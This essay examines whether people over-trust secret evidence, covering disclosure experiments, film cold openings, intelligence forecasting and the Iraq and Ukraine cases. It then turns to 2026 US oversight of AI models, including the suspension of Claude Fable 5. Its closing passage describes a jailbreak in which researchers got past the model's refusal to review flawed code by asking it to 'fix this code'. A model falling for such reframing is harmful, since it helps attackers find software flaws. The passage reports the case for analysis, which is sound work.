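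Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied withheld information with a simple game. Senders had private information and chose whether to disclose it to receivers, who had to act either way. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, as models of disclosure predict, but many receivers were not skeptical enough about what was withheld.

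Suppose the private information is a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the sender wants the receiver to guess high. If only senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, the average hidden number is 1.5. A receiver who responds to silence by guessing 3, the average of all five numbers, has learned nothing from it, while one who guesses 2 has learned something but still guesses too high on average.

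The senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld. The receivers' lack of skepticism therefore gave senders a reason to withhold information.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of skepticism when participants did not get repeated feedback. This matters for government secrets, because people can learn to distrust silence only if they find out what was withheld. If a government releases its evidence after 30 years, few of the people who trusted it will check whether they were right to.

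Moviegoers, by contrast, find out within two hours how good a film is. Studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before its release, a practice known as cold opening. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) covers 1,414 films released widely in the United States from 2000 to 2009, of which 163 opened cold. Once critics had seen the films, the mean percentile of their scores works out at about 21 for those that opened cold, compared with 53 for the rest.

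If moviegoers understood this, a cold opening should not help a bad film. But *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) found that cold openings were associated with 10 to 30 percent more box-office revenue across a set of 1,303 films. Fans also rated these films lower than the critics' scores would suggest, apparently because they had expected something better.

The 2013 paper used a regression of this form:

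log(revenue) = effect of budget, genre and other features + *b* × quality + *d* × cold opening

If everyone correctly inferred a film's quality from its missing reviews, *d* would be zero. For opening weekends from 2000 to 2005 it was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. From 2006 to 2009 it was 0.30, which corresponds to 35 percent more revenue. Over the same two periods, the share of films that opened cold rose from about 6 percent to 18 percent, possibly because studios were learning that the tactic worked.

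Brown and colleagues explained the pattern with a model in which people follow the unraveling argument for only a few steps. A moviegoer who thinks studios withhold films at random expects a withheld film to be average. One who reasons a step or two further expects a worse film but still overestimates its quality. This model fitted the data better than one in which moviegoers reason perfectly, and the estimated number of steps was fairly close to estimates from laboratory games.

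However, as the researchers warned, the film data can't prove that withholding reviews caused the extra revenue. Studios chose which films to withhold from critics, and may have picked those that would do well without reviews. Suspense and horror films were much more common among cold openings, and although the regression controlled for genre, the fans of a particular horror film may still care little about reviews. Many moviegoers may also not have noticed that reviews were missing, whereas people who hear about secret evidence know that somebody is withholding it.

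### Too little suspicion is not extra trust

Neither the game nor the film comparison shows that people think better of something because it is hidden. The film comparison set the revenue of films withheld from critics before release against that of films of similar quality that critics had been free to review. The result would be the same if moviegoers simply assumed that every unreviewed film was average, whereas the secrecy heuristic would lead people to expect hidden evidence to be better than average.

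The difference is clearer in the earlier example of ministers whose evidence has a strength from 0 to 10. A citizen who ignores their silence expects a strength of 5, which is right if all the ministers have a duty of secrecy but badly wrong if none do. A citizen who uses the secrecy heuristic expects more than 5, which is wrong in every case.

Trusting a sender that withholds information can therefore be a serious mistake when the sender is a film studio but reasonable when it is a spy agency. Before applying the same trust to a different sender, people need to know whether that sender was really forbidden to disclose the information.

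### Secrets as a source of status

Status could help explain why people give secret information more than ordinary trust. If important people have access to secrets, listeners may assume that anyone who knows a secret is important and therefore well informed.

Bergman (2026), in *This article explains the secrecy paradox, but don't tell anyone!*, examined how people use secrets to gain standing in a group. Bergman analyzed a single discussion on Flashback, a large Swedish web forum, about a rumored underground command center for the Swedish government. Over 16.5 years, 502 users wrote 7,644 posts, nearly half of them by the 20 most active users.

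Bergman identified 8,422 secrecy-related features in the posts. More than a quarter were hints, in which users implied that they knew something but could not go into details. In others, users openly proposed moving to private messages. Bergman interpreted these proposals as a way of telling everyone else that they were missing something. Users who revealed everything would have lost their advantage over the rest, so a discussion that began as an attempt to find the bunker helped to keep its location secret.

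This is evidence that people advertise secrets, and it suggests why, but it is much weaker evidence about how listeners judge them. Bergman did not measure whether readers thought the hinted claims were more accurate, and deliberately did not check whether the claims were accurate. One person coded all the posts. There was also no comparison with a discussion of something that wasn't secret, which matters because a few enthusiasts dominate many online discussions, whatever the subject.

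As with the silent ministers, outsiders can't tell a user who knows where the bunker is from one who has no idea. Bergman doubted that everyone who hinted at inside knowledge had it.

Bergman also cited a 1991 finding by Petronio and Bantz that people were more likely to pass on information if it came with the words "Don't tell anyone, but." Those words are the closest thing to a secrecy label in these studies. But people also repeat gossip because it is entertaining, so passing it on does not show that they believe it.

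### Which causes fit which kind of secret

The best-supported explanation for why people trust secret evidence they haven't seen too much is that they fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. The laboratory game and the film data both support this explanation, but it doesn't explain why people might prefer hidden evidence. The censorship experiments suggest that people can become more favorable to a message because they can't have it, though resentment of the censor may explain this.

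This failure can't explain the original results for secret evidence that people had seen, because readers of the memos had the full text. They also hadn't paid or waited for it. The remaining possibilities are that people think somebody had a good reason to hide the memo, or that they associate secrets with important people. Both are plausible, but neither has much direct experimental support.

Cost and waiting are more relevant to officials who request and pay for secret reports. The evidence for waiting is stronger because it includes several scenarios and a game with real money, while the evidence for cost comes from one researcher whose other work is disputed. Both could lead an agency to rely too heavily on its own secret reports even if its staff knew how reliable those reports were.

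## Forecasting records and historical cases: was the secret information better?

Heuer pointed out that whether people trust secret reports too much depends partly on how accurate those reports are. Forecasts are the easiest to check, because events eventually show who was right. The best-known claim, that amateurs using public information beat professional analysts with access to secrets by about 30 percent, misstates what the study behind it compared.

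### Where the 30 percent came from

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament in which teams of researchers competed to make the most accurate geopolitical forecasts. One question was whether French or Swiss investigators would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It used thousands of volunteers and called the most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters."

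Meanwhile, government analysts were making forecasts on an internal prediction market, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. A price of 60 cents for a share that pays a dollar implies a probability of about 60 percent. According to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), the market started in 2010 on a classified network, used points instead of money, and lost its funding in 2020. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on it.

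David Ignatius made the 30 percent claim public in November 2013 in his Washington Post column, *More Chatter Than Needed*. Citing an unnamed participant in the project, he wrote that the top forecasters did about 30 percent better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. By the following April, The Washington Times (2014) was repeating a version from NPR, in which the top 1 percent of the volunteers had beaten people with classified information.

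Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described the comparison differently. He said that, according to Ignatius, the project had beaten the classified prediction market by 25 or 30 percent, and that he could discuss this only because Ignatius had written about it. At first, then, readers had to judge a claim about the value of secret information without seeing the evidence, which was also secret.

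The figures that later became public come from a study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and colleagues. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, the best method in the study was 34.7 percent more accurate than the classified market. The study compared them on 139 questions between fall 2013 and early summer 2014. Fewer than a fifth of these had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so he must have relied on other data or very early results.

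### What Goldstein and colleagues compared

"34.7 percent more accurate" doesn't mean that the volunteers were right 34.7 percent more often. It refers to the Brier score, which measures error. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the simplest version is

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 70 percent chance to an event that then happens scores 0.09, and lower is better. To reduce that error by 34.7 percent, the forecaster would have had to say about 76 percent.

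Goldstein and colleagues also tested other ways of combining the volunteers' forecasts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by a research consultancy, showed that the results changed a good deal with the method.

| How the researchers combined the volunteers' forecasts | Accuracy compared with the classified market |
|---|---|
| Simple average | Notably worse |
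| Prediction market | About the same |
| Best algorithm | 34.7% better |

The best algorithm gave more weight to volunteers with good records and relevant expertise. It then moved the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent, a step called extremizing. This makes sense when each person has only part of the evidence. If many people who haven't compared notes each say 70 percent, their combined evidence may justify a higher figure. A common formula turns a probability *p* into

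*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

With *a* set at 2, a forecast of 70 percent becomes about 84 percent. The classified market had no such correction. Goldstein and colleagues also picked the best algorithm after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in its favor, but several other algorithms came within 2 percent of it.

None of the methods used only superforecasters. The winning algorithm also drew on regular volunteers, who greatly outnumbered the superforecasters. Even Mellers and colleagues (2017) described the study as superforecasters beating analysts, and Karvetski (2021) still wrote in *Superforecasters*, a Good Judgment white paper, that they were over 30 percent more accurate than the analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler have since admitted that their company's website added to the confusion.

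They also reported that, the following year, a market limited to superforecasters was about as accurate as the algorithm. Superforecasters might therefore have beaten the classified market too, but nobody has published that comparison.

### What the comparison says about secrets

Comparing the two markets is the fairest test of secret information in these results, because both groups made forecasts in the same way. The analysts could see secret material that the volunteers couldn't, yet the two markets did about equally well. Access to secrets seems to have given the analysts little or no advantage on those questions.

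This claim is more modest than the famous one but still surprising, and it has several possible explanations. The volunteers may have been better forecasters, which would have hidden a real benefit from secrets. The classified market had few active traders, and markets with little trading tend to be less accurate. A commenter on the review by technicalities and colleagues added that analysts usually specialize, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the ruble. Some analysts may have treated the market as a game or a break from work, and we don't know how often they looked up secret reports before forecasting.

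The same commenter suggested that the comparison may be better evidence about the secrecy heuristic than about forecasting skill. Analysts could have had useful secrets and lost the benefit by giving them too much weight. For example, if secret reports cut the analysts' errors by 20 percent, and relying on them too heavily then raised those errors by 25 percent, the net effect would be zero. We can't tell from the published results whether this happened or the secrets were useless to begin with.

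A tie in the tournament doesn't show that secrets are useless for locating a hidden missile, because the tournament needed questions that volunteers could attempt and that public events would settle. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment acknowledged in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'* that the company's forecasts don't add much when there is little public information, such as when political decisions rest on classified data.

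Goldstein and colleagues did give both sides the same questions. Otherwise, a difference in scores could reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than skill. Suppose two equally skilled groups both average a Brier score of 0.05 on easy questions and 0.25 on hard ones. If 80 percent of the first group's questions are easy and 80 percent of the second's are hard, the first will score 0.09 and the second 0.21, which makes the first look 57 percent more accurate.

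To isolate the effect of secret information, researchers would also have to control who sees it. They could give secret reports to a random half of a group of analysts with clearance, then ask the whole group the same questions on the same day. Comparing the two halves' answers would show whether the reports helped. Nobody appears to have published such a trial.

### Intelligence reports against the market

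Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner's 2018 study compared the classified market with finished intelligence reports from the same agencies. People with access to secret information produced both, so the study tests forecasting methods more than the value of that information.

Analysts rarely put numbers in their reports, and the phrases they use instead, such as "we cannot rule out," are hard to score. Stastny and Lehner drew 99 questions from 41 reports and posted them on the market. They also had five experienced analysts read the reports and estimate the probability that each report implied. On average, the market's probabilities were off by about 30 percentage points, and the probabilities inferred from the reports were off by about 42.

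Newer information does not appear to explain the market's advantage. The questions were posted between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out, but the market's lead was no larger on questions with longer delays. The lead also remained when readers updated their interpretations of the reports to reflect recent events.

*Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (Mandel, 2019) reanalyzed the data. Mandel, who also worked on the NATO experiment on classification, pointed out that the five readers had given their own forecasts too, before and after reading each report.

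| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Classified market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers did about as well on their own as the market, so the market's success may have had little to do with combining many opinions. Mandel also doubted that the third row measured the reports at all. Readers had just written down their own forecasts, and their interpretations of the reports correlated with those forecasts at .52. They may partly have read their own views into vague prose.

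Lehner and Stastny replied in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* (2019) that some correlation between readers' interpretations and their personal forecasts is inevitable. If you predict Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copy a weather website's predictions, the two sets will be highly correlated because both are higher in summer. They therefore also compared each reader's interpretations with other readers' forecasts, which could not have biased them. The average correlation was .43 within readers and .26 across them, which suggests that bias accounts for about 12 percent of the variation (0.43² − 0.26² ≈ 0.12).

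That answers the point about correlation fairly well. They also argued that scoring a report by what its readers understand is reasonable, since a policymaker has to read it too. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more, so two officials could easily have read the same secret report and formed opposite expectations. But the reply doesn't explain why five people working alone matched the market, and Mandel was right that the study doesn't establish the benefit of crowds.

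The table's last row matters most for judging the value of secrets, because it shows the same people forecasting the same events after reading the classified report. The reported 23 percent drop in their error looks wrong, however. Mandel gave the standard deviation of those scores as 0.355, and the largest possible value for scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.150 is 0.357. Almost every forecast would have had to be either perfect or completely wrong, and experienced analysts are usually more cautious than that. In Stastny and Lehner's own count, readers became more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that could easily be chance.

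### Iraq, 2002–2003

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a classified National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear program, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. After the invasion of March 2003, American search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program.

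The estimate included dissents from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which did not think the evidence showed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and from Energy Department experts, who doubted that the aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were for enriching uranium. The public version left out many of the qualifications. The classified version was therefore better, but its main conclusions were still wrong.

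Much of the case on biological weapons rested on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described laboratories on trucks for producing germ weapons. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed their reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which distributed about 100 of them without establishing whether he was credible. The Germans would not let American intelligence officers question him. In late 2002, a German official warned a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be inventing his story, and some CIA staff also had doubts. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, nevertheless presented the mobile laboratories to the United Nations in February 2003. CIA officers did not interview Curveball until 2004, and the agency withdrew his reports that May.

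A hundred reports from one man are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred, because if he is lying, they are all worthless. Secrecy makes this harder to notice. Agencies hide their sources' identities to protect them, so a reader may not realize that the reports all come from the same person.

United Nations inspectors, meanwhile, were reporting their findings publicly. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Security Council in February 2003 that his teams had found no such weapons, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. In March, Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. He also said that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

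The inspectors did not conclude that Iraq had disarmed, and Blix stressed that Iraq had failed to account for many banned weapons. Someone relying on the inspectors alone would have been unsure whether Iraq still had such weapons, which was closer to the truth than the confident estimate.

In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the major judgments in the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. It blamed several failures, including groupthink, in which members of a group stop questioning a shared assumption. It also found that American agencies had no human sources of their own inside Iraq reporting on these weapons after inspectors left in 1998. The inspectors had had some of the best access to information about the weapons.

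The presidential commission that reported in 2005 called US intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It also examined the president's daily intelligence briefs, which very few people could read. These briefs were more secret than the National Intelligence Estimate but not more accurate. They were more alarmist, and their repeated headlines gave the impression of many confirming reports when there were only a few sources.

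Neither inquiry tested whether officials believed the reports because they were secret. The Iraq case shows that secret information can be worse than public information, but not how much the secrecy heuristic contributed.

### Ukraine, 2021–2022

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, almost anyone could see that it was massing troops. Commercial satellites photographed the build-up, and people posted phone videos of military equipment moving west. But Russia's intentions were harder to see than its capabilities, as Jake Harrington wrote in War on the Rocks' *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*. In November 2021, a European diplomat who knew about the build-up still saw no sign that President Vladimir Putin intended to attack.

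American and British officials openly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine, while French and German officials apparently expected it to do something else. Thierry Burkhard, France's military chief, later said that French intelligence had thought a conquest would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. Rovner (2022), in *Intelligence and War*, considered this view reasonable. People looking at the same public evidence could plausibly conclude either that Putin was preparing for war or that he was trying to win concessions.

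NATO intelligence briefings reportedly helped change the skeptics' minds just before the invasion. Since everyone already knew about the troops, Rovner inferred that the briefings contained more detailed evidence of Russian plans, perhaps from human sources and intercepted communications. If so, the secret information concerned a decision that a few people were hiding, which is the kind of question where such information should help most.

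But the French also had a secret service, so even among people with secret information, some were right and others were wrong. President Biden was also ready to believe the warning, since he had called Putin a killer a year before the war. A leader who believed it only because he distrusted Putin would also have been right.

Secret information was much less help in predicting how the war would go. Russia's leaders knew their own plans and had large intelligence services, yet they badly misjudged Ukraine's defenses and its will to resist. Rovner suggested that Russian officials had an obvious incentive to tell Putin what he wanted to hear. Many American officials also expected Kyiv to fall within days.

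Secret reports about Iraq and Ukraine could carry the same classification, so a reader who relied on the classification alone would have had as much reason to believe Curveball as to believe the warning about Putin.

### What the cases leave out

People remember Iraq and Ukraine because the stakes were high and the results were dramatic, so the two cases aren't a fair sample of secret intelligence. If two agencies each make 200 major judgments, and one gets 90 percent right while the other gets 60 percent right, the first will have 20 failures and the second will have 80. A historian who knows of only five failures at each can't tell which agency is more accurate.

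In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser noted that many scholars and officials think critics of American intelligence generalize from too few cases. They added that nobody could check this because the agencies didn't systematically measure their own accuracy. Successes may also stay secret to protect the sources behind them, and some embarrassing failures may stay secret too.

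Even within a single case, the effect of secrecy is hard to separate from other causes. During the Vietnam War, CIA analysts used captured documents and interviews with prisoners to estimate the size of the insurgency, while some military officers preferred a lower, more optimistic figure. Both sides had secret information. According to Rovner, the White House forced the CIA to back down because the lower estimate supported the administration's public case for the war.

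In the Iraq case, analysts already assumed that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons, and their superiors expected them to find evidence of them. The Senate committee and the commission found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments, but the commission thought the atmosphere had discouraged skepticism. Junior analysts may also have deferred to senior ones. We could blame the secrecy heuristic only if we had some reason to think that the same people would have rejected Curveball's story if they had read it in a newspaper.

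Before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, American leaders had ample evidence of a large military build-up, as they later did before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But they misjudged Saddam Hussein's intentions and underestimated the risk of war. Secret intelligence looks much less useful when judged by Kuwait instead of Ukraine.

### Ellsberg's warning

Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND Corporation analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, described another way secrets can lead officials astray. At a party in 1968, he warned Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter government, about the effects of access to information classified above Top Secret. TaoSecurity's *Daniel Ellsberg on Secrets* reprints the passage from Ellsberg's memoir.

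Ellsberg said that Kissinger would first feel exhilarated, then foolish for having written about these subjects without knowing what officials knew. After about two weeks, he would start to think that everyone without access was a fool. It would take him two or three years to learn that the information was often inaccurate and "can lead you astray just as much as the New York Times can."

By then, he would find it hard to learn from people without clearance. Whenever one of them gave advice, he would wonder whether they would say the same after seeing the secret reports. The question is sensible, but Ellsberg thought officials found it so tiring to keep asking that they eventually stopped listening.

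An official can make this mistake even while judging the secret reports correctly. Suppose the reports justify a 60 percent chance (odds of 1.5) that a foreign government will fall. An outside expert who has spent years in the country also thinks it will fall, for reasons that aren't in the reports, and this opinion has a likelihood ratio of 2. The official should raise the odds to 3, a probability of 75 percent. An official who ignores the expert stays at 60 percent.

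The experiments on the secrecy heuristic compare how people judge secret and public information, so they don't test whether people with access to secrets stop seeking advice from those without it. Ellsberg's account is one man's recollection, though he said he had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself. He also thought that people eventually learn the limits of secret information. The small NATO experiment doesn't support this, since experience made no clear difference, but most of the learning may happen in the first few years.

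### A preference for classified sources

An agency can develop a similar habit. *From a Whisper to a Shout* (Pfaff and Miller, 2021) makes the complaint mentioned earlier, that American intelligence agencies favor classified information at some cost to accuracy. Pfaff and Miller both taught at the National Intelligence University after long government careers. They trace the preference to the rivalry with the Soviet Union, when agencies developed as closed organizations that depended on secret collection.

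Pfaff and Miller mainly argued that the agencies should speak more openly to the public, and they gave no measurements of lost accuracy. On accuracy, they cited other writers, including Cortney Weinbaum, whose 2021 article accused the agencies of a "deadly bias" toward classified sources. The complaint is worth taking seriously because it comes from people who worked inside the system, but it doesn't show how often the bias changes a conclusion.

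They also described a RAND study which found that policymakers valued accuracy and speed above all and were often disappointed by how long intelligence took to arrive. Policymakers also get information from television, newspapers and the internet. Officials who need an answer by the afternoon may use whatever is available, even if they would prefer a secret report.

The classified prediction market also complicates the complaint, because being classified was not enough to make analysts use its forecasts. One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market. Of the 25 national security professionals they interviewed, 60 percent said bureaucratic politics was an obstacle, such as analysts having no professional incentive to use the market. Some gave more than one reason, with 56 percent pointing to a lack of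 interest in numerical probabilities and 48 percent to people not knowing how accurate the forecasts were.

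## Government decisions about AI that rest on unpublished assessments

Events eventually showed whether the secret reports on Iraq and Ukraine were right, but secret assessments of AI models may never be tested this way. If officials block a model because they think it is dangerous, nobody finds out what harm it would have done. If the developer adds safeguards before release and no harm follows, the safeguards may have worked or the danger may never have been real. Outsiders therefore have to judge the decision by what officials reveal about their evidence and methods, and US officials currently reveal very little.

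### Who sees what under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. He gave agencies 60 days to develop the classified benchmarking process, which tests models for abilities such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and to set the threshold for covered frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

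The rest of the process is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also help officials choose those partners. The period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, though news reports have shortened this to 30 days before release.

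Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate." In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) expected participating companies to learn how their own models scored, though employees without security clearance might not. Hickok also noted that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress.

| | Tests and threshold | Results for a model | Framework for companies |
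|---|---|---|---|
| NSA director and the officials consulted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer of the model, if it takes part | What officials choose to share | What officials choose to share | Yes |
| Companies outside the process | No | No | No |
| Congress | No unclassified report required | No unclassified report required | No unclassified report required |
| Public | No | No | No |

A designation is based on what a model can do, so it doesn't show whether the model is safe. A very capable model with good safeguards could be designated a covered frontier model, and a model below the threshold could be dangerous for reasons unrelated to cyberattacks. People who hear that the NSA has reviewed a model may still think the agency found it safe.

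The review could also miss dangerous models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

### A framework that officials could publish

On August 3, a White House official said that the voluntary AI framework for companies had been ready by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not describe the framework's contents or name anyone who had seen it. Officials discussed it with invited companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three unnamed sources who said that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the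 details. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were at the meeting and that smaller labs were unhappy about the arrangement.

By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the White House framework for testing AI models (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). A coalition of advocates also asked Trump to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and the White House does not appear to have released it since. Some companies have signed a separate AI accord with the administration. In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of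 the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The secrecy of the framework is a better reason for suspicion than the secrecy of the tests. Trump ordered agencies to keep the benchmarking process classified, so they can't publish it however good or bad it is. He gave no such order about the framework, which the White House could publish but has chosen not to. In the disclosure models described earlier, that choice is a reason for suspicion. The suspicion should be moderate, because publishing the framework could do harm, for example if it contains companies' commercial information.

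A columnist at Semafor thought the government was not hiding a sophisticated method of testing AI, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet." Researchers still don't know exactly how large language models work, and private companies know more about AI safety than the government does. The columnist's conclusion is almost the opposite of the one the secrecy heuristic would suggest.

### Testing agreements and confidential reports

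Before the order, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to such tests in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a newsletter article, reports that the companies provide versions with few or no guardrails so that evaluators can see what the models can do. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

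CAISI published some of its own work. It compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with other models on nine public benchmarks and one internal test, so outsiders could repeat most of the comparison. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the decision. Republican Senator Ted Budd then asked Cairncross to reverse it, as Budd's office announced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

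The halt was either incomplete or temporary, because NIST, the center's parent agency, has since listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. Officials may prefer to publish results about foreign competitors, or the difference may be that anyone can download and test GLM-5.2, while American companies hand over unreleased models under private agreements. Either way, the public can learn little from the published assessments about how American models performed.

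AI regulation in the European Union and California also involves confidential reports. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI give regulators a report on the risks and safeguards of each of their most advanced models. The companies publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out commercial secrets and details whose publication would weaken the safeguards.

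California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The state's public records law does not cover these summaries. Developers must also publish their general approach to catastrophic risk and, as far as they safely can, describe the kind of material in anything they redact and why they removed it. These explanations should help readers somewhat, although in the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues an explanation did not remove the suspicion that the redactions caused.

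The public has to judge these confidential reports without seeing them, but it can read the rules about what companies must report. In the American process, the threshold for what counts as a covered frontier model is also secret.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use it.

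Two days later, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that placed both models under export controls. Anthropic would need a license to provide them abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it cut off access for everyone. This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access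 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Ten days earlier, Trump had stated in the executive order that its section on frontier models did not authorize mandatory licensing. Lutnick used a different authority, so his letter did not contradict the order's text. But for these two models, the export controls had much the same effect as a licensing rule.

Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It complained that Lutnick's letter had not included specific details of the security concern and that the government had "only given us verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It also said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the directive. Both claims can be true if Anthropic got the report from someone outside the government. It would then have known what Amazon found, but not how officials had assessed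 the findings or whether they had other evidence.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's account on June 13. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reported that Sacks said the government had imposed the controls "reluctantly."

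The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Lutnick wrote to the company that a license was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on July 1.

The two sides disagree about much of this, and some of their claims come from unnamed people who spoke to Axios.

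| Question | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| How much warning did Anthropic get? | Officials spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade it to withdraw the model. | Officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes, with no details of the threat. |
| Did it refuse to act? | Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. | Its two public statements do not mention a refusal. It argued that the finding did not justify a recall. |
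| How serious was the jailbreak? | It raised possible national security risks. | It gave users no ability unique to Mythos. |
| What had to change? | Sacks wanted the jailbreak fixed. Another official said the government first had to harden its own systems. | It trained a new safeguard against the technique. |

The two official answers in the last row would require different solutions. Anthropic could solve the problem if it was the jailbreak, but a better safeguard on Fable would have been only part of the answer if the government's own computers were too vulnerable. Lutnick gave another description on X, saying the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). He lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to certain conditions, including proactive work on security problems, according to DW, which cited a letter that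 Reuters had seen. The public can't tell from these statements whether officials had become less worried about the original jailbreak or had obtained concessions they wanted anyway.

### How strong the jailbreak evidence was

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity, to review Amazon's report. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) describes her findings. The Amazon researchers had given Fable code with known flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues, but it wrote patches when they asked it to "fix this code." They then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws.

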